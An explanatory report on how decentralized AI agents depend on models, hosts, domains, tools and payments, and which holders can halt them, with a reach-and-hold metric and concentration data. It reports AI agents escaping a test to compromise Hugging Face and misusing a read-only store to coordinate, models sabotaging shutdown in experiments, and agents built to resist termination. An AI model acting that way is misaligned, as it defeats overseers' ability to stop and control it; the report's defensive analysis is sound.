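# Where Decentralized AI Agents Can Still Be Stopped

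## What a decentralized agent still depends on

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls an AI model and acts on other systems through tools and credentials, for example to book a courier, edit files or send an email. Since late 2024, developers have published open formats that let agents belonging to different people find and message each other without a platform in between. People now call agents that work this way decentralized.

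A decentralized agent still needs a model to call, a machine to run on, a name at which others can reach it, tools, money, and businesses that accept what it does. Together these dependencies make up the agent stack. A dependency is a control point if somebody can stop or restrict the agent by withdrawing it. Anyone who has to stop an agent needs to know who holds each control point and how much of the agent's activity ends when that holder acts.

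### The parts of an agent

The model does the reasoning, but on its own it only takes in text and returns text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email.

A decentralized agent depends on a program, which engineers usually call a harness, to act on the model's replies. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness handles everything except the reasoning: it carries out tool calls, keeps the memory, passes messages between agents, users and outside services, and logs each step. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a loop turns the model and harness into an agent. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action named in the reply, adds the result to the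 description and calls the model again. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both write and edit software, as examples of harnesses.

Memory consists of the notes that the program keeps from one call to the next. Credentials are the passwords, access keys and signing keys that make other systems accept its requests. Both normally sit with the program, outside the model, so a task can continue after the agent loses its model, and some programs switch to a different model after repeated failures. A task can also continue after the process running it is lost. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the example of a research agent that saves its state after each stage and resumes from the saved notes, so a copy of those notes is enough to restart the work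 on another machine.

The program also contains the permission rules, which sort actions into those that go ahead automatically, those that need a person's approval and those that the operator forbids. A sandbox, the technical boundary around the process on its machine, is a separate safeguard, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* distinguishes between the ways the two fail. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the files in its own workspace, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. Because the operator writes the permission rules, they do not restrain an operator who means harm.

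### One task, step by step

A wholesaler in Lisbon might tell its agent to find and book a courier for a crate that must reach Hamburg by Friday. The agent program runs on a rented server and uses a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers and which customers reach over the internet.

1. The instruction arrives at the agent program. The machine belongs to a cloud company, which can switch it off.
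2. The program gathers the instruction, its notes and a list of available tools and sends them to the model provider. The provider checks the access key, runs the model and returns text. In the usual arrangement the model retains nothing between calls, so the program sends the relevant history each time, and the provider receives a running record of the task.
3. The reply names a tool, a web search, and the words to search for. The program checks its permission rules and passes the request on to the search company's machines.
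4. The results come back to the program, which sends them to the model provider. The cycle repeats, perhaps a dozen times, until a reply names a courier.
5. The courier has an agent of its own. The wholesaler's program looks up the courier's domain name, fetches a short description file from that address and sends a booking request. This touches the companies behind the domain name, the courier's hosting company and, out of the wholesaler's sight, whichever model the courier's agent uses.
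6. The program pays with a stored credential. A bank, card network or wallet company lets the payment through and the courier accepts it.
7. The program writes a note of the booking to its memory, on the cloud company's disk, and reports to the wholesaler.

The errand depended on at least six outside parties: the cloud company, the model provider, the search company, the companies behind the domain name, the payment company and the courier. Some had much more power over it than others. If the search company had refused, the program would probably have tried another search tool and lost a few seconds. If the cloud company had switched off the server, the errand would have ended until somebody started the program elsewhere. An operator can remove the model provider, and possibly the cloud company, by running an open-weight model (one whose parameter files anyone can download) on its own hardware,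 but it would still depend on the other four.

### What agent protocols do

An agent protocol is a shared format that agents use to find and communicate with each other or with tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, covers the link between an agent and its tools, as in steps 3 and 4. The MCP documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which lets one plug work with many devices. A tool's owner writes an MCP server, a program that offers functions such as "search" or "create an invoice", and any agent program that supports MCP can call them. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes servers that run on the user's own machine and servers that run in the cloud. When a server runs in the cloud, the hosting provider controls execution and can refuse it.

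The current version of the Model Context Protocol, from July 2026, abolished sessions. Earlier versions began with a handshake between agent and server and then kept a connection state. Now each request carries its own identification and any copy of the server can answer it, so switching off one copy of a tool server does not stop an agent from using the tool while other copies still answer. But according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the tool's name now travels in the message's outer headers, where a gateway (a checkpoint through which an organisation routes its traffic) can read it and refuse the call without parsing the contents.

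The maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP developer libraries at that release. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the figure above 400 million. Download counts are a poor measure of use because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. The tools' capabilities are more informative. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of about 177,000 publicly available tools, in which the share that change something in an outside system, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

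The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers step 5, where one agent hands work to another. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed path on its domain that lists what it can do, where to send requests and how to authenticate. The caller sends a message and usually gets back a task with an identification number, which it can use to follow the task until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, an engineer's guide to the current version, stresses that the caller sees the card and the state of the task, but never the model, tools or memory behind them. The caller can ask for a task to stop, but the program on the other side has to stop it. Since August 2026, A2A has been part of the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts MCP. The foundation maintains the specifications, but the traffic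 runs directly between the parties, so the foundation can't shut it off.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), developed by an open-source community, is meant to let agents find and identify each other without a central directory. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) specifies a decentralized identifier for each agent, a name tied to a cryptographic key pair whose private key stays with the owner. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the handshake between two agents. Agent A sends agent B a signed request containing its identifier. B retrieves the public document for that identifier, checks A's signature against the key in it, and issues a temporary pass. The two can then encrypt their messages end to end, so a company relaying the messages cannot read them.

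An agent can find others in two ways. If it knows a domain, it can fetch a list of the public agents there and follow that list to further domains. Alternatively, agents can register with a search service, which indexes them and answers queries. Chang and colleagues call this second route centralized, and a search service that many agents relied on would in effect be a directory. ANP, however, lets anyone run one. A caller that already has an agent's identifier, or the address of its description, needs neither route, as the call sequence in *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) shows.

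These formats do not determine who should be allowed to take part. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes an extra layer to decide this, in which a registrar and a root authority vouch for an agent's identity before others can discover it. This layer would bring back the kind of gatekeeper that ANP is designed to avoid.

### What peer-to-peer design leaves in place

Peer-to-peer design lets agents find each other, exchange messages and identify themselves without a platform. No platform can close an agent's account, because there is no platform account, and no relay can pick out messages by content. This independence is partial, since ANP runs on ordinary domain names and web servers, and its recommended identifiers resolve to a file on a web domain. The protocols also do not supply the model, the machines, the money or the services on which an agent acts, and an agent that uses ANP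 gets these from the same companies as any other agent.

| Layer | What the agent needs from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A reply to every call in the loop | The model provider; for a locally run model, the operator |
| Agent program and memory | The loop, the permission rules, the saved notes | The operator, or a platform that runs agents for customers |
| Machines | Computing power, storage, an internet connection | Cloud and hosting companies; the operator, if it owns the hardware |
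| Names | A domain and a certificate by which others locate and verify it | Domain registries and registrars, certificate issuers |
| Finding and messaging | Addresses of other agents and a channel to them | The agents' operators under A2A or ANP; otherwise a platform |
| Tools | Actions such as searching or sending email, with credentials for them | The tool's owner, and the registry (catalogue) that lists it |
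| Money | A way to take payment and to pay bills | Banks, card networks, stablecoin issuers, exchanges, whoever has the wallet's key |
| Services | Acceptance of what it sends, orders or posts | Counterparties: the websites and businesses on which its actions take effect |

The last column includes the word "usually" because some developers have tried to decentralize the machines and the money as well. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) study agents that keep their keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. The agents run on hardware that many independent owners rent out for tokens. Hu and Rong introduce the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly such infrastructure resists intervention by any single party. They report that on the platform Spore.fun, even the people who deploy an agent cannot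 terminate it or obtain its keys. Truth Terminal, an AI persona that attracted a $50,000 Bitcoin investment, ranks much lower on their scale because it depended on an X account that the company could have suspended.

The Spore.fun case is the best evidence that the table can fail, but it removes only one actor who could stop the agent, the deployer. A sealed processor keeps the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside, but the owner can still switch the machine off. The agent then needs another machine that will run it and a way to recover its keys there. Hu and Rong acknowledge that such an agent is still vulnerable to failures at any layer. They also note that an agent can fully control its funds and still lose its social media account.

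### An invented agent, and four meanings of "stop"

An invented example helps to separate the layers. Somebody sets up an agent that emails small firms, offering nonexistent refurbished laptops at a good price in return for a deposit. Two copies of the agent program run on servers from two hosting companies, and both call the same hosted model through one paid account. The agent has its own domain, with a plausible shop and an agent card for buyers who purchase through their own agents. It emails its victims through a commercial email service, which it calls as a tool. Deposits arrive in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and the agent pays its hosting bills from the same wallet. After the first week, the operator stops checking on the agent and nobody reads the complaints, but it continues to send offers.

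Several people could fairly claim to have stopped this agent and mean different things. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of the power to interrupt running systems, Perez (2026) attributes the difficulty of stopping agentic systems to divided control, because many actors each control one part and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. For the firms receiving the emails, a halt means ending the harmful activity, not just slowing it down or ending a single copy of the agent.

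Shutting down one of the two servers stops one copy. The other copy keeps running, and if the two share their notes, it can take over the first one's unfinished correspondence. Large systems have the same problem on a far bigger scale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there's "no single plug to pull" because companies could turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many of them.

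Stopping the operator means acting on the person or firm behind all the copies, through an arrest, a court order or the closure of their accounts. This can stop even copies that nobody has counted. Here the operator has stopped communicating and may be impossible to find, so the shared accounts are a better target. Both copies fail if the model provider closes the account they use. A victim can sometimes end the harm to itself without identifying anybody. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Such a defense protects only one target, and agents blocked at one company can try others until someone finds out who runs them.

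A halt can also stop a whole class of agents that share a dependency, whoever operates them. In the clearest recent instance, which Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the public one did not return worldwide until July 1. If the laptop agent had depended on one of them, it would have stopped working that day unless its program was set to switch to another model. So would every lawful business that had built on the same models. This collateral damage, meaning the lawful activity that a halt stops along with its target, tends to grow with the size of the class.

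Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Its emails are still in the inboxes, and some firms have paid. The protocols don't help. Under A2A, trying to cancel a finished task returns an error. Getting a deposit back depends on whoever can freeze or return the tokens, and neither of the hosting companies that switched off the servers can do that.

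## Finding where a given agent can be stopped

Somebody who has to stop the laptop agent can perhaps get two or three companies to act on the first day. To choose which ones to ask, they can list everything the agent depends on and find out who holds each dependency. They then need to work out what the agent could use instead and how long it would take to switch. With that information, they can rank the control points by how much of the activity would stay stopped if the holder acted.

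### From dependencies to holders

Stopping a given agent requires identifying the company, and if possible the account, behind each layer of its stack. Outsiders can identify some of these. The headers of a laptop offer will usually show which email service sent it, public records show which registrar sold the domain, and the deposit request contains a wallet address. The model is the hardest to identify, because neither an email nor an agent card shows which model wrote the text.

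Firms that run their own agents can plan in advance how to stop them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises them to inventory all their agents and give each workload an identity whose access they can revoke. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, adds that this identity should be separate from that of the employee who launched the agent. Otherwise the firm can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee too.

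A victim holds none of the control points, so it also needs to know who can put pressure on those who do. In *Control point analysis*, Clark (2012) asked which actors across the internet as a whole can exercise direct control, what options they have, and how others can influence them. A firm that has paid for nonexistent laptops cannot suspend a domain itself, but it can complain to the registrar, which can suspend it, or go to the police, who can seek a court order.

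The substitutes available to the agent depend a good deal on whether anyone is looking after it. The laptop agent's operator has stopped checking on it, so only substitutes that its program can reach unaided count. The program may be able to switch to another hosted model using a setting the operator wrote months ago. Opening a new hosting account may require a payment card and an identity check, and an unattended program may be unable to provide either.

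Some protocol designers are trying to make it easier for agents to change providers. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed architecture for decentralized agent networks, requires identifiers that survive such a change. This lets an honest business move to a new host without losing its contacts, but it also lets an agent do the same after its host has removed it. Hosting is therefore a weaker control point than it would be if the host also issued the identifier.

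### Six sites and what a stop achieves at each

Perez identifies six places where someone can stop a running agentic system. In this scheme, the deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a stop achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends new output | The program may still carry out instructions it already has |
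| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Shuts down the program there | Somebody can start the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Ends the model's answers to requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
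| The compute hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not what runs on them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Shuts off the equipment | Logs may be corrupted, and effects elsewhere remain |

The model provider appears twice because it can either refuse requests from a single customer or take down the servers that run the model, which affects every customer they serve.

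Stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already issued, because other systems carry them out. Suppose that on Friday morning the laptop agent's model writes 400 offers, and the program schedules them with the email service for delivery over the weekend. At noon the model's provider closes the account. The agent cannot write any more offers, but the 400 still go out on schedule unless somebody cancels them at the email service. If the program had kept the queue on its own server, shutting down that server would have stopped them.

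Stopping the program, by contrast, leaves the model available to everyone who calls it, including the agent's second copy on the other server and any new copy that uses the same paid account. Switching off one rented machine therefore doesn't alert the model provider, and the operator only has to restart the agent.

Perez argues that an outsider can nevertheless reliably stop an agent at the program that acts on the model's replies. The model can resist shutdown only through this program, which is ordinary software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces. Telling the model to stop is much less dependable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most of the models resisted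 more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. The situations were contrived, so the results don't show how often models resist in ordinary use, but they are reason enough not to count an instruction to the agent as a control point.

Perez points out that the six sites are not a complete list. They leave out domain names and money, and the laptop agent relies on both. Perez also adds a seventh site in a note, after OpenAI's escaped test agents used a shared store of software components to message each other. They were supposed only to read from the store. Closing it would have hampered their coordination, though each agent could have carried on alone. The numbering is not an order for shutting the sites down, and the order matters because cutting the power first can destroy the records of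 what else the agent had set in motion.

Agents would be easier to stop through their hardware if chips needed permission to keep working. Researchers have proposed processors that run only while the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a license, so the chips would stop by default. Perez notes that such a scheme depends on who decides on renewal, and on what evidence.

### Seven tests of a control point

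A dependency can appear on the list and still be a poor place to act. Seven tests help to sort them.

*Necessity* means that the harmful activity ends if the agent loses the dependency and finds no replacement. The laptop agent cannot write new offers without a model, but if it lost its agent card, it would miss only the buyers who shop through their own agents. Whether money is necessary depends on who pays the bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and payment, and the agent stops when somebody ends the process or withdraws its credentials. At the next level, the agent pays its own bills. Income becomes necessary because the agent can last only while its expected income covers model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts. Its host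 also remains necessary, since losing the machine can disable the agent however much money it has.

The *number of holders* is how many parties would have to act. For the laptop agent, that is two hosting companies to shut down the servers, or one provider to shut off the shared model account. The best-known example of a small number comes from email spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported research finding that banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis handled the payments for 95% of the spam that advertised products.

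*Ease of substitution* covers the time and cost of a replacement, and whether the program can make the change without a person. Virus Bulletin noted that spammers rarely switched banks because of the cost. That is encouraging, but the three banks were still willing to serve them at the time. The same article warned that closing those banks might not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam does not directly sell anything.

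*Recognition* is the holder's ability to pick out the agent among its other customers. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the simple case for an off switch assumes that people can identify dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The laptop agent's email service is much better placed to recognize it than its hosting companies, which see two ordinary rented servers, because the email service sees the text of the offers and receives the complaints. Sherlock suggests that firms route their agents through a gateway that looks for sudden spikes in calls, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials. When nobody knows where the agent runs, the search may fail. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that finding the hardware behind a rogue AI could be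 very difficult or effectively impossible.

*Speed* is measured from the first sign of harm to when the halt takes effect, and much of that time is human delay. Perez recounts two accidents on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. In February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The machinery was the same both times, though two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference. Credentials that expire on their own remove some of this delay, because the agent loses access unless somebody renews them.

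*Authority* is the right to order or carry out the halt, and a way to check who is asking for it. A party that is able to stop an agent may doubt that it has the right to. IT Brew gives the example of an agent built into business software, where it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology decides. Obeying without checking who is asking is also dangerous. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

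*Collateral damage* limits which halts are worth attempting. Closing the laptop agent's email account should inconvenience only the agent and its operator. For wider halts, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that a shutdown plan must identify which functions have to continue by independent means. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers the extreme case of an AI that has spread across personal computers. It suggests further research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid and into weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, but says that shutting down such a system may not be feasible at all. Few agents could do enough harm to justify either measure.

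### Reach and hold

Two of these tests, the number of holders and the ease of substitution, lend themselves to a rough calculation. *Reach* is the share of the agents concerned that depend on the control point. *Hold* is the share of the agents reached that are still stopped after a stated time. The effect of a halt is one multiplied by the other:

effect = reach × hold after the stated time

Suppose that other people copy the laptop fraud until 100 agents are running it (all figures here are invented). An agent counts as stopped when it sends no more offers. Of the 100 agents, 70 call the same hosted model, so that provider's reach is 0.7. The provider closes all 70 accounts. A day later, 35 of those agents are still silent and the other 35 have moved to another model, so the hold is 0.5. The effect after a day is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, meaning that 35 of the original 100 agents are stopped.

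The multiplication is simple. It is useful because it keeps reach and hold separate, and they come from different evidence. Anyone who knows which agents use which supplier can estimate reach before acting, but hold can be measured only after a halt or from records of earlier ones. The 95% in the spam research measured reach and did not show how long the spammers would have needed to find other banks.

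The answer also depends on the time chosen. The next table counts time from when the holder receives a request, so a holder that has not yet acted has a hold of zero. The figures are again invented and apply to the same 100 agents.

| Control point | Reach | Hold after one hour | Effect after one hour | Hold after one month | Effect after one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider closes accounts | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
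| Email service closes accounts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Largest hosting company shuts down servers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Largest registrar suspends domains | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Stablecoin issuer freezes wallets | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

After one hour the model provider is clearly the best place to act, because its staff can close accounts in minutes and most of the agents have not yet switched away from it. A month later nearly all of them have, and the provider's effect has fallen from 0.63 to 0.07. The stablecoin issuer becomes more effective with time. In this example it waits several days for a legal order, and freezing a wallet stops nothing at first because the operators have paid for the servers in advance. When the rent falls due, agents with no reserve and no attentive operator go offline. Others have collected enough through new wallets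 to continue, so the issuer's hold is only 0.3.

The gap between 0.07 and 0.08 is not meaningful, because a slightly different guess would reverse it. The issuer's lead is more robust. The issuer would stay first at one month with any hold above about 0.09, because 0.9 × 0.09 is just over the hosting company's 0.08. But if new wallets were so easy to set up that the hold was 0.05, the issuer would fall to fourth. Anyone using the measure for a real decision should find out which guess decides the ranking and focus on checking it.

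Reach and hold count every agent equally, so if ten of the 100 send most of the offers, it makes sense to count offers instead. They also don't measure collateral damage, which has to be judged separately from the ranking. A hosting company that can only shut down whole machines, with other customers' work on them, may rank well and still be the wrong choice.

For a fraud that sends thousands of offers an hour, whom to call first depends on the one-hour figures. The request to the stablecoin issuer should still go out the same day, because it is the slowest to take effect.

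### Two easy mistakes

A supplier can have a large share of the market and still be almost useless as a control point. Suppose 90 of the 100 laptop agents use the same search company to find the addresses of small firms. Its reach is 0.9, higher than the model provider's. But if nearly all the programs have a second search tool configured, only two of the 90 might still be stuck a minute after the search fails, and the effect would be 0.02. Customer counts don't show this, so someone has to check what the program does when that happens. If it tries the next tool on its list, the supplier is not a useful control point.

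The other mistake is to treat one account as the whole operation. A hosting company that has closed the laptop agent's account may consider the complaint resolved, but it hosted only one of the two copies. Measured by copies, its reach was 0.5, while the shared model account, which both copies used, had a reach of 1.

This error gets worse when an operation starts new copies. According to Qu and colleagues, the operation survives when new copies appear faster than holders take old ones down. If hosting companies remove four copies a day and five new ones start, the operation grows by one copy a day even though every takedown succeeds. In April 2026 they found limited evidence that agents could support themselves economically over long periods, so for now the new copies may well need a person's help or money.

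The remedy is to look for what the copies share. Qu and colleagues distinguish replicas with their own wallets from replicas that share one, and describe the shared wallet as a centralized control point. The same reasoning applies to the model account and domain that the laptop agent's two copies share. The agent's imitators may have only their suppliers in common, and closing the original's accounts would not affect them.

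## Measuring how concentrated the dependencies are

An attempt to halt all of the laptop agent's imitators can stop only those that depend on their most common supplier. Researchers and companies have published figures on the models that agents call, the networks that carry their tools and the ways agents identify themselves to websites. Each figure describes one sample at one time, and some were outdated within months.

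### Models behind finished products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 agent products as they stood on December 31, 2025, chosen from 95 candidates found through AI-assisted searches. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, act through tools, be available to the public and need no programming. It also needed either wide public interest or a prominent developer. The list has 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public information, without testing how the products behave.

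In their introduction, Staufer and colleagues write that nearly all of the 30 products rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. But in their detailed findings, they write only that "the majority" rely primarily on those families, and that Chinese developers run their own models. Five of the products come from companies incorporated in China. If all five use their makers' models, at most 25 of the 30 products, or 83%, rely on the three families.

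That ceiling assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google act together, and each of them alone reaches less. Their hold on customers may also be limited, because nine of the products in the index explicitly let customers choose among model providers. A customer who lost access to one could select another.

The sample leans toward agents that are fairly easy to stop. Staufer and colleagues left out companies' internal systems, development frameworks and tools that do only one kind of work. Each product counts once, however many users it has. If somebody wrote the laptop agent's program and ran it on a rented server, that agent would not appear at all. Decentralized communication was also rare among the products in the sample. Twenty supported MCP for reaching tools, but only six, all business platforms, supported the agent-to-agent protocol A2A.

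### The shift on OpenRouter

A count of products does not show how heavily people use each model. The largest public record of use comes from OpenRouter, a company that lets developers call hundreds of models through a single interface. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion of these tokens. Its five authors work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. They saw only records of the time, the model, the company that ran it and the number of tokens, not what users wrote. Between November 2024 and November 2025, closed models from outside China handled an average of 70% of weekly tokens, open-weight models from outside China 13.7%, and Chinese open-weight models 13.0%. The Chinese open-weight share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and came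 close to 30% in some weeks of 2025.

By the end of that period, no open-weight model had more than a quarter of the open-weight tokens. New models could win substantial use within weeks of release, which Aubakirova and colleagues read as a sign that switching is easy. Easy switching makes it harder to stop agents through their model supplier, because a developer who can switch quickly to save money can also do so after losing an account. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Lindy.ai, a startup whose assistants manage email and calendars, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll and moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model.

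American companies using OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since February 8, with a peak of 46%, according to a July 2026 CNBC report summarized by Quartz (2026). The average for the previous twelve months was 11%. Later in July, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of about 60% and a GuruFocus estimate of 63% for the first week of the month. All of these figures are well above the earlier 11% average, but the gap between 46% and 63% is too wide to trust either as a precise share.

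OpenRouter's ranking then changed again. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data to September 15, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was in first place. By the week of November 23 to 29, it had dropped out of the top ten and a DeepSeek model led by a wide margin. The totals for that week come from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026), and the figures for individual American models from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

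| Models | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the week's total |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 100 | 39.7% |
| The six other Chinese models in the top nine | 65.9 | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.9 | 5.5% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in tenth place | 4.3 | 1.7% |
| All other models | 67.8 | 26.9% |

The leading model handled roughly as many tokens in one week as Aubakirova and colleagues analyzed in their whole study. Its 40% share of all tokens contradicts their finding that no open-weight model dominates.

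The etnet report put Chinese use at 11.9 times American use, but that ratio covers only the top nine models. Adding Nvidia's model lowers it to about nine. If every token in the last row went to American models, Chinese models would still have handled 66% of the total, but the ratio would be only 1.9. A single week is also weak evidence. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111 trillion tokens for the top Chinese models in the week before, so their volume rose by almost half in seven days.

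OpenRouter warns that its rankings leave out the rest of the market, including calls that customers send directly to a model's developer, so a firm that buys Claude from Anthropic does not appear in them. Data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, suggest that this omission is large. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's customers that spend money on AI paid for any model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. The 60% and the 6.1% are compatible because the first is a share of tokens on a single platform and the second is a share of firms. Only the 6.1% measures use by ordinary businesses, though Ramp's customers are also a selected group.

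Even within OpenRouter, the choice of unit can reverse the conclusion. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026), estimated that in July Anthropic handled 12 to 13% of the platform's tokens but received more than half of the money spent there. Tokens are probably the better unit for stopping agents, because they follow activity more closely than money does. But token counts don't measure the number of agents, since one program that rereads a long file at every step can use more tokens than a thousand short fraudulent emails.

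### Who runs the open-weight models

A rise in the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter does not mean a rise in agents that no company can cut off. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026, last revised in August) put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models. All of those tokens were produced on companies' servers and passed through OpenRouter. NPR found that some users download Chinese models and run them themselves, but that many pay hosting companies such as Featherless, a San Francisco firm that offers access to about 30,000 models.

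The companies that hold the control point have changed. When an agent calls Claude, Anthropic can refuse it. When an agent calls an open-weight model, the developer can refuse requests to its own servers but cannot recall copies that others already run. The companies running those copies can refuse requests instead. DonanımHaber reports that more than 40 providers offer the leading DeepSeek model through OpenRouter. A model with 40% of the tokens may therefore have no single host with more than a few percent, or one host may serve most of it. The rankings don't show which is true because they group tokens by model and by the model's author. OpenRouter could find out, because each record in the 2025 study identified the provider.

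All of this traffic also depends on OpenRouter. Suppose the laptop agent called the DeepSeek model through an OpenRouter account. If one host refused the agent, another might still serve it, but if OpenRouter closed the account, the agent would lose access to all of them at once. It would have to find a host that sells access directly, and somebody would have to open an account there.

OpenRouter's figures on applications suggest that this arrangement is common among agents that people run themselves. In mid-September, Hermes Agent, an open-source program that runs continuously and remembers earlier sessions, ranked first among applications that let OpenRouter track their use. It used 1.61 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Anthropic's Claude Code, in second place. Anyone can install Hermes Agent on their own machine, but these calls still depended on OpenRouter and on whoever ran the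 model. The list excludes applications that did not opt in, presumably including those whose operators want to conceal their activity.

### Networks that carry the tools

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, sampled 179 of the servers through which agents reach tools over the internet. The sample included all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that hosts and lists such servers. The Smithery servers were the 50 most used, 50 from the middle of the ranking and 50 from much further down. Only 76 of the 179 servers accepted a connection within five seconds. Of those, 65 had internet addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Google and Amazon had three each, Microsoft had one, and two other networks had the remaining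 four.

He summarized the result with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the largest network's share of the servers, s₂ is the next largest's, and so on, with the shares adding up to 1. If one network carried all the servers, H would be 1, and if ten networks carried equal shares, it would be 0.1. Sohail's figure is 0.736, and he counts anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. The inverse, 1/0.736, or about 1.36, is the number of equal-sized networks that would give the same concentration.

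The index alone gives a lower and an upper bound on the largest network's share, s₁. No share is bigger than s₁, so replacing one factor in each square with s₁ can't lower the sum. The new sum is s₁ × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ), which equals s₁ because the shares add up to 1. So s₁ is at least H, or 73.6%. The original sum includes s₁², so s₁² can't exceed H, and s₁ is at most √0.736, or 85.8%.

The combined share of the smaller networks, 1 − s₁, gives a tighter lower limit on s₁. The sum of their squared shares is largest when one network holds the whole 1 − s₁, so H ≤ s₁² + (1 − s₁)². Since H = 0.736 and s₁ is already known to be above one half, s₁ must be at least 84.3%. The index alone therefore places the largest network's share between 84.3% and 85.8%. The counted share is 65 out of 76, or 85.5%.

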